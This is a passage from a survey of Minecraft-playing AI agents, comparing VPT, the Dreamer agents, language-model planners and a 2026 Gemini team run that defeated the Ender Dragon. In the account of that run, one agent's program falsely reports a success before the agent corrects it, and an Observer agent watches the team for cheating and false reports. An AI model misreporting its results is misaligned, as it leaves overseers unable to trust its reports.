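Baker and colleagues ran the same training from three starting points, and ran it once more without the penalty.

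| Starting point | Penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks from leaves |
| Model cloned from all the videos | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

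Everything made of wood, stone or coal is worth 12 points in total, and everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth 24. An average of 13 therefore fits an agent that gets stuck at iron ore, and 25 fits one that usually makes the iron pickaxe and sometimes finds a diamond. The diamond pickaxe hardly affects the average, because at a success rate of 2.5% its 8 points add about 0.2, less than 1% of the total.

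Baker and colleagues trained each version only once, but luck is unlikely to explain the wide gaps between 0, 13 and 25. The stall without the penalty is harder to interpret, because that version also had a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) about one seventh as large. The lower rate was the best of five the researchers tried, and at the normal rate the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The penalty may have helped partly by making larger adjustments safe.

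### DreamerV3: learning from imagined play

VPT depended on people at nearly every stage. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) aimed to train an agent to find diamonds with no human play to copy. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

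DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time. The *world model* compresses what the agent receives at each step into a short code. It uses that code, a memory of earlier steps and the chosen action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It learns by comparing its predictions with what happened in the agent's own past episodes.

The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the *actor* chooses the actions. Both learn from imagined play. The computer picks a moment from a past episode, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, the actor chooses again, and so on for about 16 steps. The game itself does not run during this. The estimated return at each imagined step *t* is

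Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is the predicted chance that the episode continues, and v is the critic's estimate. The setting λ (0.95) determines how much weight the imagined steps get compared with the critic's estimate. Training makes the actor's choice more likely if the return is higher than that estimate and less likely if it is lower.

Sixteen steps are less than a second of play. Nearly everything that matters in Minecraft happens after the imagined sequence ends, so the critic has to account for it. Once the critic has learned that holding three iron ingots is valuable, the actor can learn to smelt iron without imagining the pickaxe. Hafner told Scientific American that the world model was the key to the agent's success. Trying out actions in the model takes less computing than running the game.

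Hafner and colleagues built their test on MineRL. The agent saw a 64 by 64 pixel image and a list of its items, and it could craft an item with a single command. It earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to a diamond, and its score rose or fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it gained or lost. Unlike in the MineRL competitions, a diamond was worth no more than a log. An episode lasted 30 minutes unless the agent died first.

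They also made blocks easier to break, using a setting from an earlier OpenAI study, so the agent did not have to hold down a button for long.

Another fault, since repaired, may have affected older results. The original MineRL environment ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes went straight into the inventory, but when it landed on the ground, the episode ended before the agent could pick it up. Hafner and colleagues found that many successful episodes ended this way without the reward. If the competition's test environment had the same fault, some entrants' agents may have mined diamonds that were never counted.

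Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent played more than 2,700 episodes, and all ten found at least one diamond. By the end of training, the agents obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes.

They ran three other learning algorithms in the same environment, and none of them found a diamond.

| Algorithm | Average points out of 12 |
|---|---|
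| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

A typical DreamerV3 episode scored about nine points, which means it got as far as iron ore and a furnace but not an iron pickaxe. In the same environment, the standard algorithm PPO averaged five milestones, about as far as a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues used a refinement of PPO for VPT, but in VPT's environment it never learned to collect logs reliably when it started from a random network. The one-command crafting and faster digging in DreamerV3's environment therefore explain much of why DreamerV3 could learn from scratch when VPT's algorithm could not. DreamerV3's advantage over PPO within the same environment is better evidence for its method.

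Each DreamerV3 agent trained on one GPU for nine days. Hafner and colleagues compare this with VPT's 720 GPUs for nine days, but the VPT figure covers only the cloning from web video, and VPT's agent had to craft with a mouse. Still, DreamerV3 showed that a single research group with modest hardware could reproduce a diamond result, which few groups could do with VPT.

### Dreamer 4: learning only from recordings

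Hafner and colleagues wanted Dreamer 4 to learn without practising in the game, because a half-trained robot cannot safely practise in the real world. They trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, which include attempts at the diamond pickaxe. The agent plays through the native interface and receives the full 640 by 360 picture.

The researchers first trained a world model to predict the next picture from the last 9.6 seconds of video and the player's actions. The model generates each picture by starting from random noise and removing it in four passes, which is fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time. A human player attempted 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or placing torches, and completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. The Dreamer 4 model's weaknesses are its short memory and its inventory,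 where items sometimes blur or change.

Next, the network learned to imitate the contractors' actions for a named task and to predict whether the task had succeeded. The researchers used the log of game events that comes with the recordings to mark 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" and "craft stick".

Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, with the predicted successes as rewards. Training makes actions that do better than expected more likely and the rest less likely, regardless of the size of the difference. It also penalises the agent for choosing actions that the imitating version would rarely choose. VPT uses the same penalty with the two policies swapped, which discourages the agent from giving up human habits rather than from picking up strange ones. An agent that practises in an imperfect simulation needs Dreamer 4's version more, because it could otherwise learn to exploit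 the simulation's mistakes.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in the real game. They compared Dreamer 4 with VPT's early-game model, taken before reinforcement learning, and with Gemma 3, Google's open model for text and images, which they trained to imitate the same recordings.

| Item | VPT, cloning only | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
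| Planks | 65.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 91.6% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 76.7% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0% | 42.4% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

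VPT collected some cobblestone without making a pickaxe, either from chests or from blocks broken by creepers, monsters that explode next to the player. An agent can therefore reach a milestone by accident rather than by skill, though this matters less for later milestones.

Baker and colleagues reported that their original cloned model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per episode. Hafner and colleagues found in their tests that the same model made a table in only 1.7% of episodes. If both figures hold, it made an average of about 11 tables in each of those episodes.

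Dreamer 4's lead over VPT is smaller than it looks. Hafner and colleagues compared it with VPT's cloned early-game model, not with the agent that was then trained by reinforcement learning and made iron pickaxes in over 80% of ten-minute episodes. That choice is fair because the comparison covers only agents that never practiced in the game. But Baker and colleagues' house-building model also learned without practice, and it made wooden and stone tools. Hafner and colleagues left it out, so the zeros in the VPT column understate what cloning achieved in 2022.

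Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 used a hundred times less data than VPT, but they count all the web video that Baker and colleagues found. VPT was trained on only 70,000 hours of it, so the ratio is closer to 28.

### What made Dreamer 4 work

Hafner and colleagues also tested versions of the agent with parts removed. The "task list" in the table below is a fixed sequence of 25 instructions they wrote for the test, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds.

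| Version | Task list | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | No | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation on top of the world model | No | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | Yes | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 imitation | Yes | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation on top of the world model | Yes | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Full Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | Yes | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

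The success rate for making an iron pickaxe stayed below 1% with either the world model or the task list alone, but reached 16.9% with both. Adding imagined practice raised the rate by another 12 percentage points and cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

The task list affects how to interpret Dreamer 4's result, because the agent did not have to work out that stone comes before iron or remember which step it had reached. It still had to carry out each step with a mouse and keyboard. Rewards during VPT's training steered it towards the right items, but at test time it had no list and had to decide for itself what to do next.

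Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven of its 1,000 episodes, while the version without imagined practice found none. This difference is probably not pure luck. If the two were equally good, the chance that all seven successes would come from Dreamer 4 would be about 1 in 128.

Dreamer 4's weak point was the search for diamonds. It made an iron pickaxe in 290 of the 1,000 episodes, and at most 7 of those, about 2%, led to a diamond. VPT found a diamond in about 25% of the episodes in which it had an iron pickaxe, even though its episodes lasted only ten minutes.

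Dreamer 4's successes also came early, after 20.7 minutes on average. If its chance of finding diamonds had stayed constant from when it got an iron pickaxe, at about 13 minutes, until the end of the hour, the average would have been around 36 minutes. So the agent seems to have become less able to find diamonds as the episode went on. It may have died and lost its tools, or worn out the pickaxe. The task list ends with an open-ended instruction to mine diamonds. If the list does not restart after a death, an agent with an empty inventory would still be on that instruction.

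Hafner and colleagues cloned a policy from the contractors' recordings alone, without a world model or a task list, and it made a crafting table in 63.8% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for VPT's early-game model. This also raises a question about VPT, because Baker and colleagues had argued that labelled recordings are far more useful for training an inverse model than for cloning a policy directly.

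Differences between the two tests could explain this. Baker and colleagues' direct cloning used a small model and at most 1,000 hours of free play and tree chopping. Hafner and colleagues had recordings of people building houses and trying to get the pickaxe, and they trained only on the stretches in which someone completed a relevant task. A few thousand hours of people doing the relevant tasks may be more useful than tens of thousands of hours of free play. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' finding that their house-building model improved far more than their early-game one.

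### Three results that do not line up

The headline numbers for the three agents are close to useless as a ranking, because nearly everything behind them differs.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Diamond pickaxe | One diamond | One diamond |
| Crafting | Mouse and menus | One command | Mouse and menus |
| Block breaking | Normal | Easier | Normal |
| Human recordings | About 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
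| Practice in the game | At least 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Help with the order of steps | Rewards for 15 items in training | Rewards for 12 items in training | List of 25 steps during the test |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes, or until death | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Episodes with a diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

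Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 0.4%, but Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per episode. Its result is still more impressive than the small difference suggests, because it had harder controls and no practice in the game. Neither comes near VPT's diamond rate, but VPT had more than 100 times as much practice as DreamerV3.

Each result is good evidence for a narrower claim. VPT's training runs show that imitation can make reinforcement learning possible where random exploration fails, since the run that earned nothing and the one that earned a reward of 13 differed essentially only in their starting network. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn to complete the whole chain of steps to a diamond without human examples if the controls are simple and each item on the way earns a reward. With Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues showed that practice inside a learned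 simulation can carry over to the real game.

Neither Dreamer agent could have made the diamond pickaxe in its test. DreamerV3 used the MineRL competition's crafting commands, which cover wooden, stone and iron tools but not diamond ones. Dreamer 4 trained on 20 tasks, which did not include making a diamond pickaxe.

A rough estimate of Dreamer 4's pickaxe success rate is still possible. The rate would have been about 0.09% if Dreamer 4 had turned diamonds into pickaxes as rarely as VPT, in about one case in eight, and about 0.6% if it had done so as often as the contractors, in four cases out of five. Both estimates are well below VPT's 2.5% in ten minutes.

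### Successors in 2026

Researchers still train Minecraft agents on video, but the diamond pickaxe is no longer their main focus. In July 2026, Pantograph, a startup that wants to build general models for robots, released a model called Pan. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan as a four-billion-parameter model that takes its goal as a picture. If a user shows it a frame of a house with a wooden floor, Pan tries to make the game look like that.

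Pan learns this from videos by hindsight relabelling, which treats a later frame of a video as the goal and whatever the player did before it as a successful way to reach it. The model learns to estimate how likely it is to reach a given goal from a given situation, which requires neither a reward nor a record of key presses. A smaller set of recordings with actions is then used to link these estimates to the controls. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote in an online discussion that the training set contained about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT's.

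Alex contrasted this with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward for every task. Pan can attempt goals that nobody chose before training. That makes it more flexible than any of the three agents above, but not necessarily better at long tasks. Pantograph groups its tests into basics, building, mechanisms, combat and difficult environments, with no category for the diamond pickaxe. The goals include walking to a village, extending a wall, and harvesting and replanting a crop.

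A picture of a player holding a diamond pickaxe could in principle set the task, but it gives no hint that the agent should start with a tree. The earlier results suggest that such hints matter a lot. Without its task list, the imitating version of Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in one episode in a thousand.

Faisal (2026) reported in November, in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*, that Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, who led the work on Dreamer 4, have left DeepMind and founded Embo, which builds world models for humanoid robots. The longest Minecraft run of the year came from agents with no special training on the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four Gemini 4 agents defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours by writing programs instead of pressing keys.

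## Agents that plan with a language model

An agent that learns only by playing has to discover that it needs stone before iron. A language model's training text includes guides to the game that explain this, so it can write the kind of task list that Hafner and colleagues wrote by hand for Dreamer 4. Since 2023, many researchers have used a language model to choose each next step and another program to carry it out. Their agents obtain a diamond in less than 1% to about two thirds of attempts, and much of that variation comes from differences in the program that does the playing.

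### Planner and controller

These agents have two main parts. The planner receives the goal and a description of the situation, and writes a series of subgoals, such as three logs, then planks, then a crafting table. The controller carries out one subgoal at a time in the game. In the agents closest to human play, the controller is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and chooses an action 20 times a second. The planner may run only a few times in an episode.

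Separating the planner from the controller saves a lot of training. The planner needs no practice in Minecraft, and the controller only has to learn short tasks that recur in many plans, such as chopping a tree. However, one failed subgoal can block all the later ones. In their study of DEPS, Wang and colleagues count at least 13 subgoals on the way to a diamond. A controller that completes each subgoal 90% of the time completes all 13 in only 25% of attempts, and one that completes each 70% of the time does so in 1%.

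### DEPS: the same planner with two controllers

DEPS plans with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex writes each plan as a short program whose steps name an item, a quantity and a tool. When a step fails, DEPS turns the agent's inventory and surroundings into text, prompts a language model to explain the failure, and has Codex rewrite the plan. For example, if the plan was to mine iron ore with bare hands, the explanation is that the ore needs a stone pickaxe, and the new plan makes one first.

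Often the agent could do several things next. DEPS then uses a small network, the selector, to estimate how many steps each subgoal g would take from the current position. If that estimate is μ(g), the selector picks g with probability

p(g) = exp(−μ(g)) ÷ Σ exp(−μ(h))

where the sum runs over all the available subgoals h. Quick subgoals are therefore more likely. In a savanna, where only acacia trees grow, the selector favours chopping an acacia over looking for an oak.

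Rewriting the plan made the largest difference to DEPS's success rate. The agent made basic wooden items in 28.6% of attempts with only its first plan, and in 79.8% with as many rewrites as fit in Codex's context window. Diamonds were much harder. DEPS obtained one in 0.59% of its ten-minute episodes, and never when limited to five rewrites. Wang and colleagues gave five other language-model planners the same controller, and none of them obtained a diamond.

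Wang and colleagues also tested DEPS with an "oracle" controller, which stands in for a controller that carries out the plan. DEPS obtained a diamond in 60% of attempts with the oracle and in 0.6% with the real controller, which they had trained by behavioural cloning.

The planner succeeded in about 60% of attempts, and the real controller then completed the task in about 1% of those. If the controller did no better on the remaining 40%, a perfect planner would raise the overall success rate from 0.6% to only about 1%. A perfect controller would raise it to about 60%.

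Their tests of single skills show where the real controller fell short.

| Subgoal | Time allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 1 oak log | 30 seconds | 39% |
| Mine 1 cobblestone with a pickaxe | 30 seconds | 95% |
| Mine 1 iron ore with a stone pickaxe | 2.5 minutes | 40% |
| Mine 3 iron ores with a stone pickaxe | 2.5 minutes | 16% |
| Mine 1 diamond with an iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 35% |
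| Craft an item at a crafting table | 30 seconds | 90% |
| Smelt an item in a furnace | 30 seconds | 80% |

Multiplying the success rates for the log, the cobblestone, the three iron ores and the diamond gives about 2.1%. The agent also has to craft three pickaxes and a furnace at a crafting table and smelt the iron, which lowers the product to about 1.1%. This is close to the measured 0.59%, but the estimate is crude because it ignores that an agent can retry failed subgoals, needs more than one log and has only ten minutes to finish.

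Collecting three iron ores is the step in this list most likely to fail, ahead of getting the diamond. An agent is more than twice as likely to collect one ore as three, but the iron pickaxe requires all three.

Planning was also unsolved. Wang and colleagues ran DEPS in a text-only version of the game, which keeps the recipes and mining rules but has no world to move through. Even without a controller that could fail, the planner reached a diamond in only 50% of attempts.

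### Remembering what worked

An agent can plan better without retraining by storing earlier attempts and showing the relevant ones to the language model. This memory is the main addition in JARVIS-1, which Wang and colleagues built after DEPS. It holds only successful plans, each with its task and a picture of the situation in which the agent made the plan.

When JARVIS-1 gets a new task, the language model works backwards from the goal to the items it needs, and the agent searches its memory for plans that produced them. If several match, it prefers those whose stored picture looks most like the current one. The planner's instructions include these plans as examples. The agent filled its memory by practising on tasks that a language model picked from a list, and after four rounds the memory held 425 successful attempts.

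JARVIS-1 also checks a plan before acting on it. The language model goes through the steps and keeps a running count of the inventory, so it can catch errors such as crafting an axe without a crafting table. DEPS would find such an error only by trying the plan. According to Wang and colleagues, JARVIS-1 usually needs two or three rewrites to get a workable plan, whereas DEPS needs more than six.

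In the same test, JARVIS-1 succeeded in 8.99% of diamond tasks and DEPS in 2.42%. Both started with an iron axe and played on "peaceful" difficulty. JARVIS-1 crafts with single commands and mines using STEVE-1, a version of VPT trained to follow short written instructions. Wang and colleagues often traced failures on diamond tasks to STEVE-1, which did not reliably carry out the plan. They also found that ChatGPT did nearly as well as the stronger GPT-4 once it had JARVIS-1's memory.

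Optimus-1 uses the same controller and has two memory stores. The first is a graph of recipes, which the agent fills partly by experiment. It receives random materials, tries to make something, and adds the recipe to the graph if it works. Li and colleagues supply some longer plans from the Minecraft Wiki. The second store holds pictures from earlier attempts, including failed ones, matched to the subgoal the agent was pursuing at the time.

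During play, the language model regularly compares an image from before the subgoal with the current one. Using stored examples of all three cases, it decides whether the agent has finished the subgoal, should carry on or needs a new plan. This catches an agent that has fallen into a cave or is swimming in the sea when it should be chopping wood.

Li and colleagues removed parts of Optimus-1 to see what each one adds.

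| Version | Iron tasks | Diamond tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| Planner and regular checks | 18.11% | 1.11% |
| With stored attempts added | 24.19% | 1.86% |
| With recipe graph added | 38.33% | 2.42% |
| With both added | 53.33% | 9.59% |

The two stores together help far more on the diamond tasks than either does alone. Examples of failure also seem to help. The agent completed 7.89% of diamond tasks when it retrieved only successes and 6.39% when it retrieved only failures. The small differences in the diamond column are weak evidence, because at 30 attempts per task the 2.42% rate would mean about four successes.

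Memory can raise a success rate several times over even if the controller is the main obstacle. A subgoal that the agent starts without the right tool fails with any controller, and regular checks can rescue a subgoal that has got stuck. Li and colleagues still name STEVE-1's limited ability to follow instructions as the main limit on harder tasks.

### Scripts and programs instead of a trained controller

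In 2023, Zhu, Chen and colleagues built Ghost in the Minecraft, an agent without a trained controller. Its language model chooses from a short list of structured actions, such as mining or crafting a named item, and hand-written scripts carry them out. The agent also stores text about the game and its earlier successes. It obtained a diamond in 67.5% of attempts at ObtainDiamond, the older single-diamond task.

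Ghost in the Minecraft's success rate is more than 100 times that of DEPS and close to the 60% that DEPS reached with an oracle controller. Its scripts play a similar role to the oracle, since drifting aim does not make them miss a log. It also has an advantage in information. In the JARVIS-1 study, Wang and colleagues list it among the agents that depend on privileged information.

In Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in the same year, GPT-4 writes its own programs for the Mineflayer library. If a program crashes or has the wrong effect, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. Voyager saves the programs that work, so a later program for making an iron pickaxe can call an earlier one for smelting. GPT-4 also proposes the next task, based on what the agent has and what it has already done.

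Voyager reached diamond tools in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting. Because a round can cover a few seconds of play or several minutes, this result can't be converted into a success rate within a game-time budget. One success in three runs is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

MP5 is one of the few agents with a reported success rate for the diamond pickaxe itself. Li and colleagues list it as 23.33%, compared with 15.71% for their own agent, Optimus-1. MP5 crafts with a single command, and its tools read a map of the nearby blocks.

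A language model can also help an agent without playing the game. In Auto MC-Reward, a language model writes the reward function for reinforcement learning as code, checks the code for mistakes, and revises it based on descriptions of the trained agent's failures. The agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts in MineDojo. It acts through a network that learned by trial and error, so it differs from the other trained agents only in the source of its rewards.

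| Agent | What carries out the plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | Network trained by cloning | One diamond in 10 minutes | 0.59% |
| DEPS | Oracle controller | One diamond in 10 minutes | 60% |
| JARVIS-1 | STEVE-1, crafting commands | Diamond pickaxe, "peaceful", iron axe at the start | 6.22% |
| Optimus-1 | STEVE-1, crafting commands | Diamond pickaxe in 30 minutes, extra diamonds | 15.71% |
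| Ghost in the Minecraft | Hand-written scripts | One diamond | 67.5% |
| Voyager | Programs it writes itself | Any diamond tool | 1 of 3 runs |

The success rates in the table can't be used to rank the planners, because no two of these studies used the same conditions. But the agents with trained controllers all have success rates below 20%, and the two highest rates come from an oracle and from scripts.

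### Newer planners, the same controller

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so a newer planner might fix much of this. *MineEvolve* (2026) is a good test because it compares five agents on 70 tasks, each with five different language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Four of the agents (DEPS, JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 and the new MineEvolve agent) use STEVE-1 as their controller. The fifth, Optimus-2, is a successor to Optimus-1 and has its own controller.

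The MineEvolve agent learns from its failures in more detail than its predecessors did. After each subgoal, it records whether the subgoal succeeded, what changed in the inventory, what type of failure occurred, and whether the agent was still making progress. A language model turns successes into reusable procedures called "skills" and repeated failures into "remedies". For example, if the agent keeps walking towards a tree without collecting any wood, the remedy is to break the block in the way or take another route. The planner then changes only the unfinished part of its plan.

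These are the success rates for four of the task groups, averaged over the five language models.

| Agent | Wooden items | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 with no planner | 25.6% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DEPS | 84.0% | 17.6% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| JARVIS-1 | 92.9% | 35.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Optimus-1 | 98.0% | 46.1% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Optimus-2 | 98.8% | 53.0% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| MineEvolve | 98.4% | 54.8% | 12.6% | 14.9% |

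A planner is necessary, because STEVE-1 alone never completed a gold or diamond task. The choice of language model matters much less than one might expect. The MineEvolve agent's success rate on diamond tasks ranged from 10.9% with GLM-4.7 to 18.9% with GPT-5.5, and its success rate on wooden tasks was above 97% with every model.

The older agents' success rates barely changed with their new planners. JARVIS-1 completed 8.99% of diamond tasks in its own study in 2023 and averages 9.0% here. Optimus-1 went from 11.61% to 11.2%, and DEPS from 2.42% to 2.6%. JARVIS-1 started with an iron axe in 2023 and Optimus-1 with extra diamonds in 2024, so harder conditions here may hide some gain from better planning. Any gain was still small compared with the distance to 100%.

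The gold tasks show the same weakness. A golden pickaxe takes three ingots and two sticks, so a planner that can write a plan for an iron pickaxe needs to add only one more ore. Yet the MineEvolve agent completed 54.8% of iron tasks and 12.6% of gold tasks, a lower rate than on diamond tasks. Gold and diamond ore are both rare and deep underground, and the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine either, so long underground searches seem to cause more trouble than long recipes.

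The planner still matters. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the language model, the agent completed 17.06% of diamond tasks when its remedies drew on the detailed records, and 10.28% when they drew only on whether each subgoal had succeeded. Practice also raised the agent's completion rate on diamond tasks, from 9.0% to 15.8% over 400 episodes, by which point it had 143 skills and 191 remedies. The gains shrank over time, with 2.2 percentage points coming from the first 50 episodes and only 1.4 from the last 200.

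*MineEvolve* does not include a test with an oracle controller, so it cannot show how much of the 85% failure rate is due to the controller. It also does not report the diamond pickaxe separately from the easier goals in its diamond group, such as a single diamond. Still, poor plans are unlikely to explain a failure rate this high, since the planner handles wooden tasks almost perfectly and has every recipe.

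### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind described a run that went far beyond the diamond pickaxe. Faldor and colleagues put four agents, all running on the language model Gemini 4 Argon, into a new Minecraft world with one goal: to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents beat it after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

These are general-purpose coding agents, with the same tools they use for software work. Each one controls a player by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. A program might walk the player to a place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. It returns text, such as the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and the agent then writes the next program. The agent decides what to do, Mineflayer's pathfinding plugin works out the route, and Mineflayer itself handles the digging, without a trained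 controller.

Faldor and colleagues did not assign roles to the agents or write any game strategy for them. The agents knew they were a team of four and could use any means within the rules of survival mode. They could talk through the game's chat and share notes in a common memory. A fifth agent, the Observer, did not play but watched for cheating and false reports. It found no cheating. The game ran in version 1.20.4 on "easy" difficulty, in a randomly generated world, with cheat commands switched off.

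Ten minutes in, an agent named janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another agent, auratian, answered with a different plan. The agents soon settled into roles, with gyldenia gathering food and other supplies, bulicame searching underground for diamonds, janesick handling smelting and toolmaking, and auratian preparing a portal to the Nether. The Nether is a second, more dangerous dimension that players have to visit to reach the dragon. Within two hours the team had iron tools, diamonds and a finished portal, which auratian lit at 1 hour 42 minutes.

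The rest took another 25 hours. To reach the dragon, players need twelve Eyes of Ender, which they make from ender pearls and blaze powder. Ender pearls come from Endermen, tall monsters that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, where an Enderman doesn't fit, and had collected 15 pearls after five and a half hours. Blaze powder was harder to get, because the blazes that drop it guard fortresses in the Nether. Bringing it home took more than six hours, and janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

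A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, the underground structure that contains the way to the dragon. During the eleventh hour, janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the right room. On the way there, auratian drowned and dropped all twelve eyes, which bulicame picked up two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted them.

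The players spent half the run fighting the dragon, which killed them 69 times. They kept losing because crystals on top of ten tall pillars restored the dragon's health, which the team did not discover until about hour 21. auratian then worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside each pillar. Destroying all ten took 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. bulicame had 2.5 of 20 health points left when the dragon died.

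The four agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and sent 229 chat messages. They died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player, and monsters caused most of the deaths. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four used the fix, in a total of 655 programs. One of auratian's programs falsely reported a success, and auratian corrected it two minutes later.

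Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost up to the win at about $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard one. They also give the main reasons for caution. Mineflayer shows the agents exactly which blocks surround them, even behind solid rock, and it gave them the dragon's internal state during the fight. On the "easy" setting, monsters do less damage than on higher settings and hunger cannot kill a player. Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, so the run does not test learning an unfamiliar game. It was also a single run, the first the researchers tried.

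The DeepMind team cites two other projects, both from September 2026, that also beat the dragon. The AI Bengineering project used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on "normal" difficulty, which is harder than DeepMind's setting, but the agent could call 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. A project by R. Malde paired a planner with a second model that selects actions. It played on "peaceful" in a fixed world that speedrunners use. The DeepMind team used no ready-made tools beyond the standard library and did not choose a world in advance.

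### A finished game without a success rate

This run does not measure a success rate for finishing the game, because one success in one attempt is consistent with any true rate from about 2.5% upwards. It therefore can't be read as a score of 100% on the diamond pickaxe task, even though finishing the game is much harder.

The run also had no time limit. The team obtained diamonds within the first two hours, while tests of the diamond pickaxe allow between 10 and 60 minutes. The game kept running while the agents were thinking, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. An hour of this run therefore contains about 24 minutes of activity per player, whereas an agent that acts at every step, like VPT, is active for the whole hour.

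Results from four players working together are not comparable to results from one, either. If each player independently has a 30% chance of finding diamonds within an hour, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A team can also divide the steps, so that bulicame could look for diamonds while janesick was still smelting.

Nobody asked the agents to make a diamond pickaxe, and they could have won without one. A Nether portal is made of obsidian, which only a diamond pickaxe or better can mine, but players can instead form the obsidian in place by pouring water over lava. Destroying the dragon's crystals doesn't require a pickaxe either.

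The low success rates in *MineEvolve* are compatible with the victory over the dragon, partly because the dragon attempt had more players and more time. If each player had a 15% chance of getting diamonds in any given half hour, about the MineEvolve agent's rate on diamond tasks, four players would have 16 chances in two hours. The probability that at least one of them would succeed is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. The real chance is probably lower, because players spend most of the first half hour getting tools, but an agent that usually fails a short test can still be likely to succeed in a long one.

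The way the agents act explains more of the difference. STEVE-1 has to recognise ore in a picture, turn towards it and hold down the left mouse button until it breaks. A Mineflayer program looks up the ore's position, even through rock, and walks there. This removes the kind of failure that ended nearly all of DEPS's attempts, and leaves the language model to do what it does best, deciding what to do next and finding mistakes.

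Gemini 4 Argon is a much stronger model than any of the five planners in *MineEvolve*, so a single run cannot separate the model's contribution from the library's. EviCraft gives better evidence on this, because every model except the weakest made far more pickaxes once its tools could read hidden ore.

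## What the task leaves out

Researchers use the diamond pickaxe task hoping that an agent that can finish it could handle other long tasks too. There is good reason to doubt this, since the recipes are public, milestones reveal the route, finding diamonds depends partly on luck, and developers can train an agent on this sequence of steps alone.

### Recipes anyone can look up

The recipes never change, and language models have been trained on players' guides that contain them, so the task mostly tests whether a model can carry out a plan it already has.

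*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the planning that was left. The team designed their agent to operate desktop software, then tried the design on Minecraft. Before testing, they turned the recipe files of version 1.16.5 into a graph of 613 items joined by 848 links and worked out a plan for every item a player can craft. During play, the agent looks up an item's plan by name and drops the steps its inventory already covers.

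Human players know the recipes too, and OpenAI's contractors still failed most of the time.

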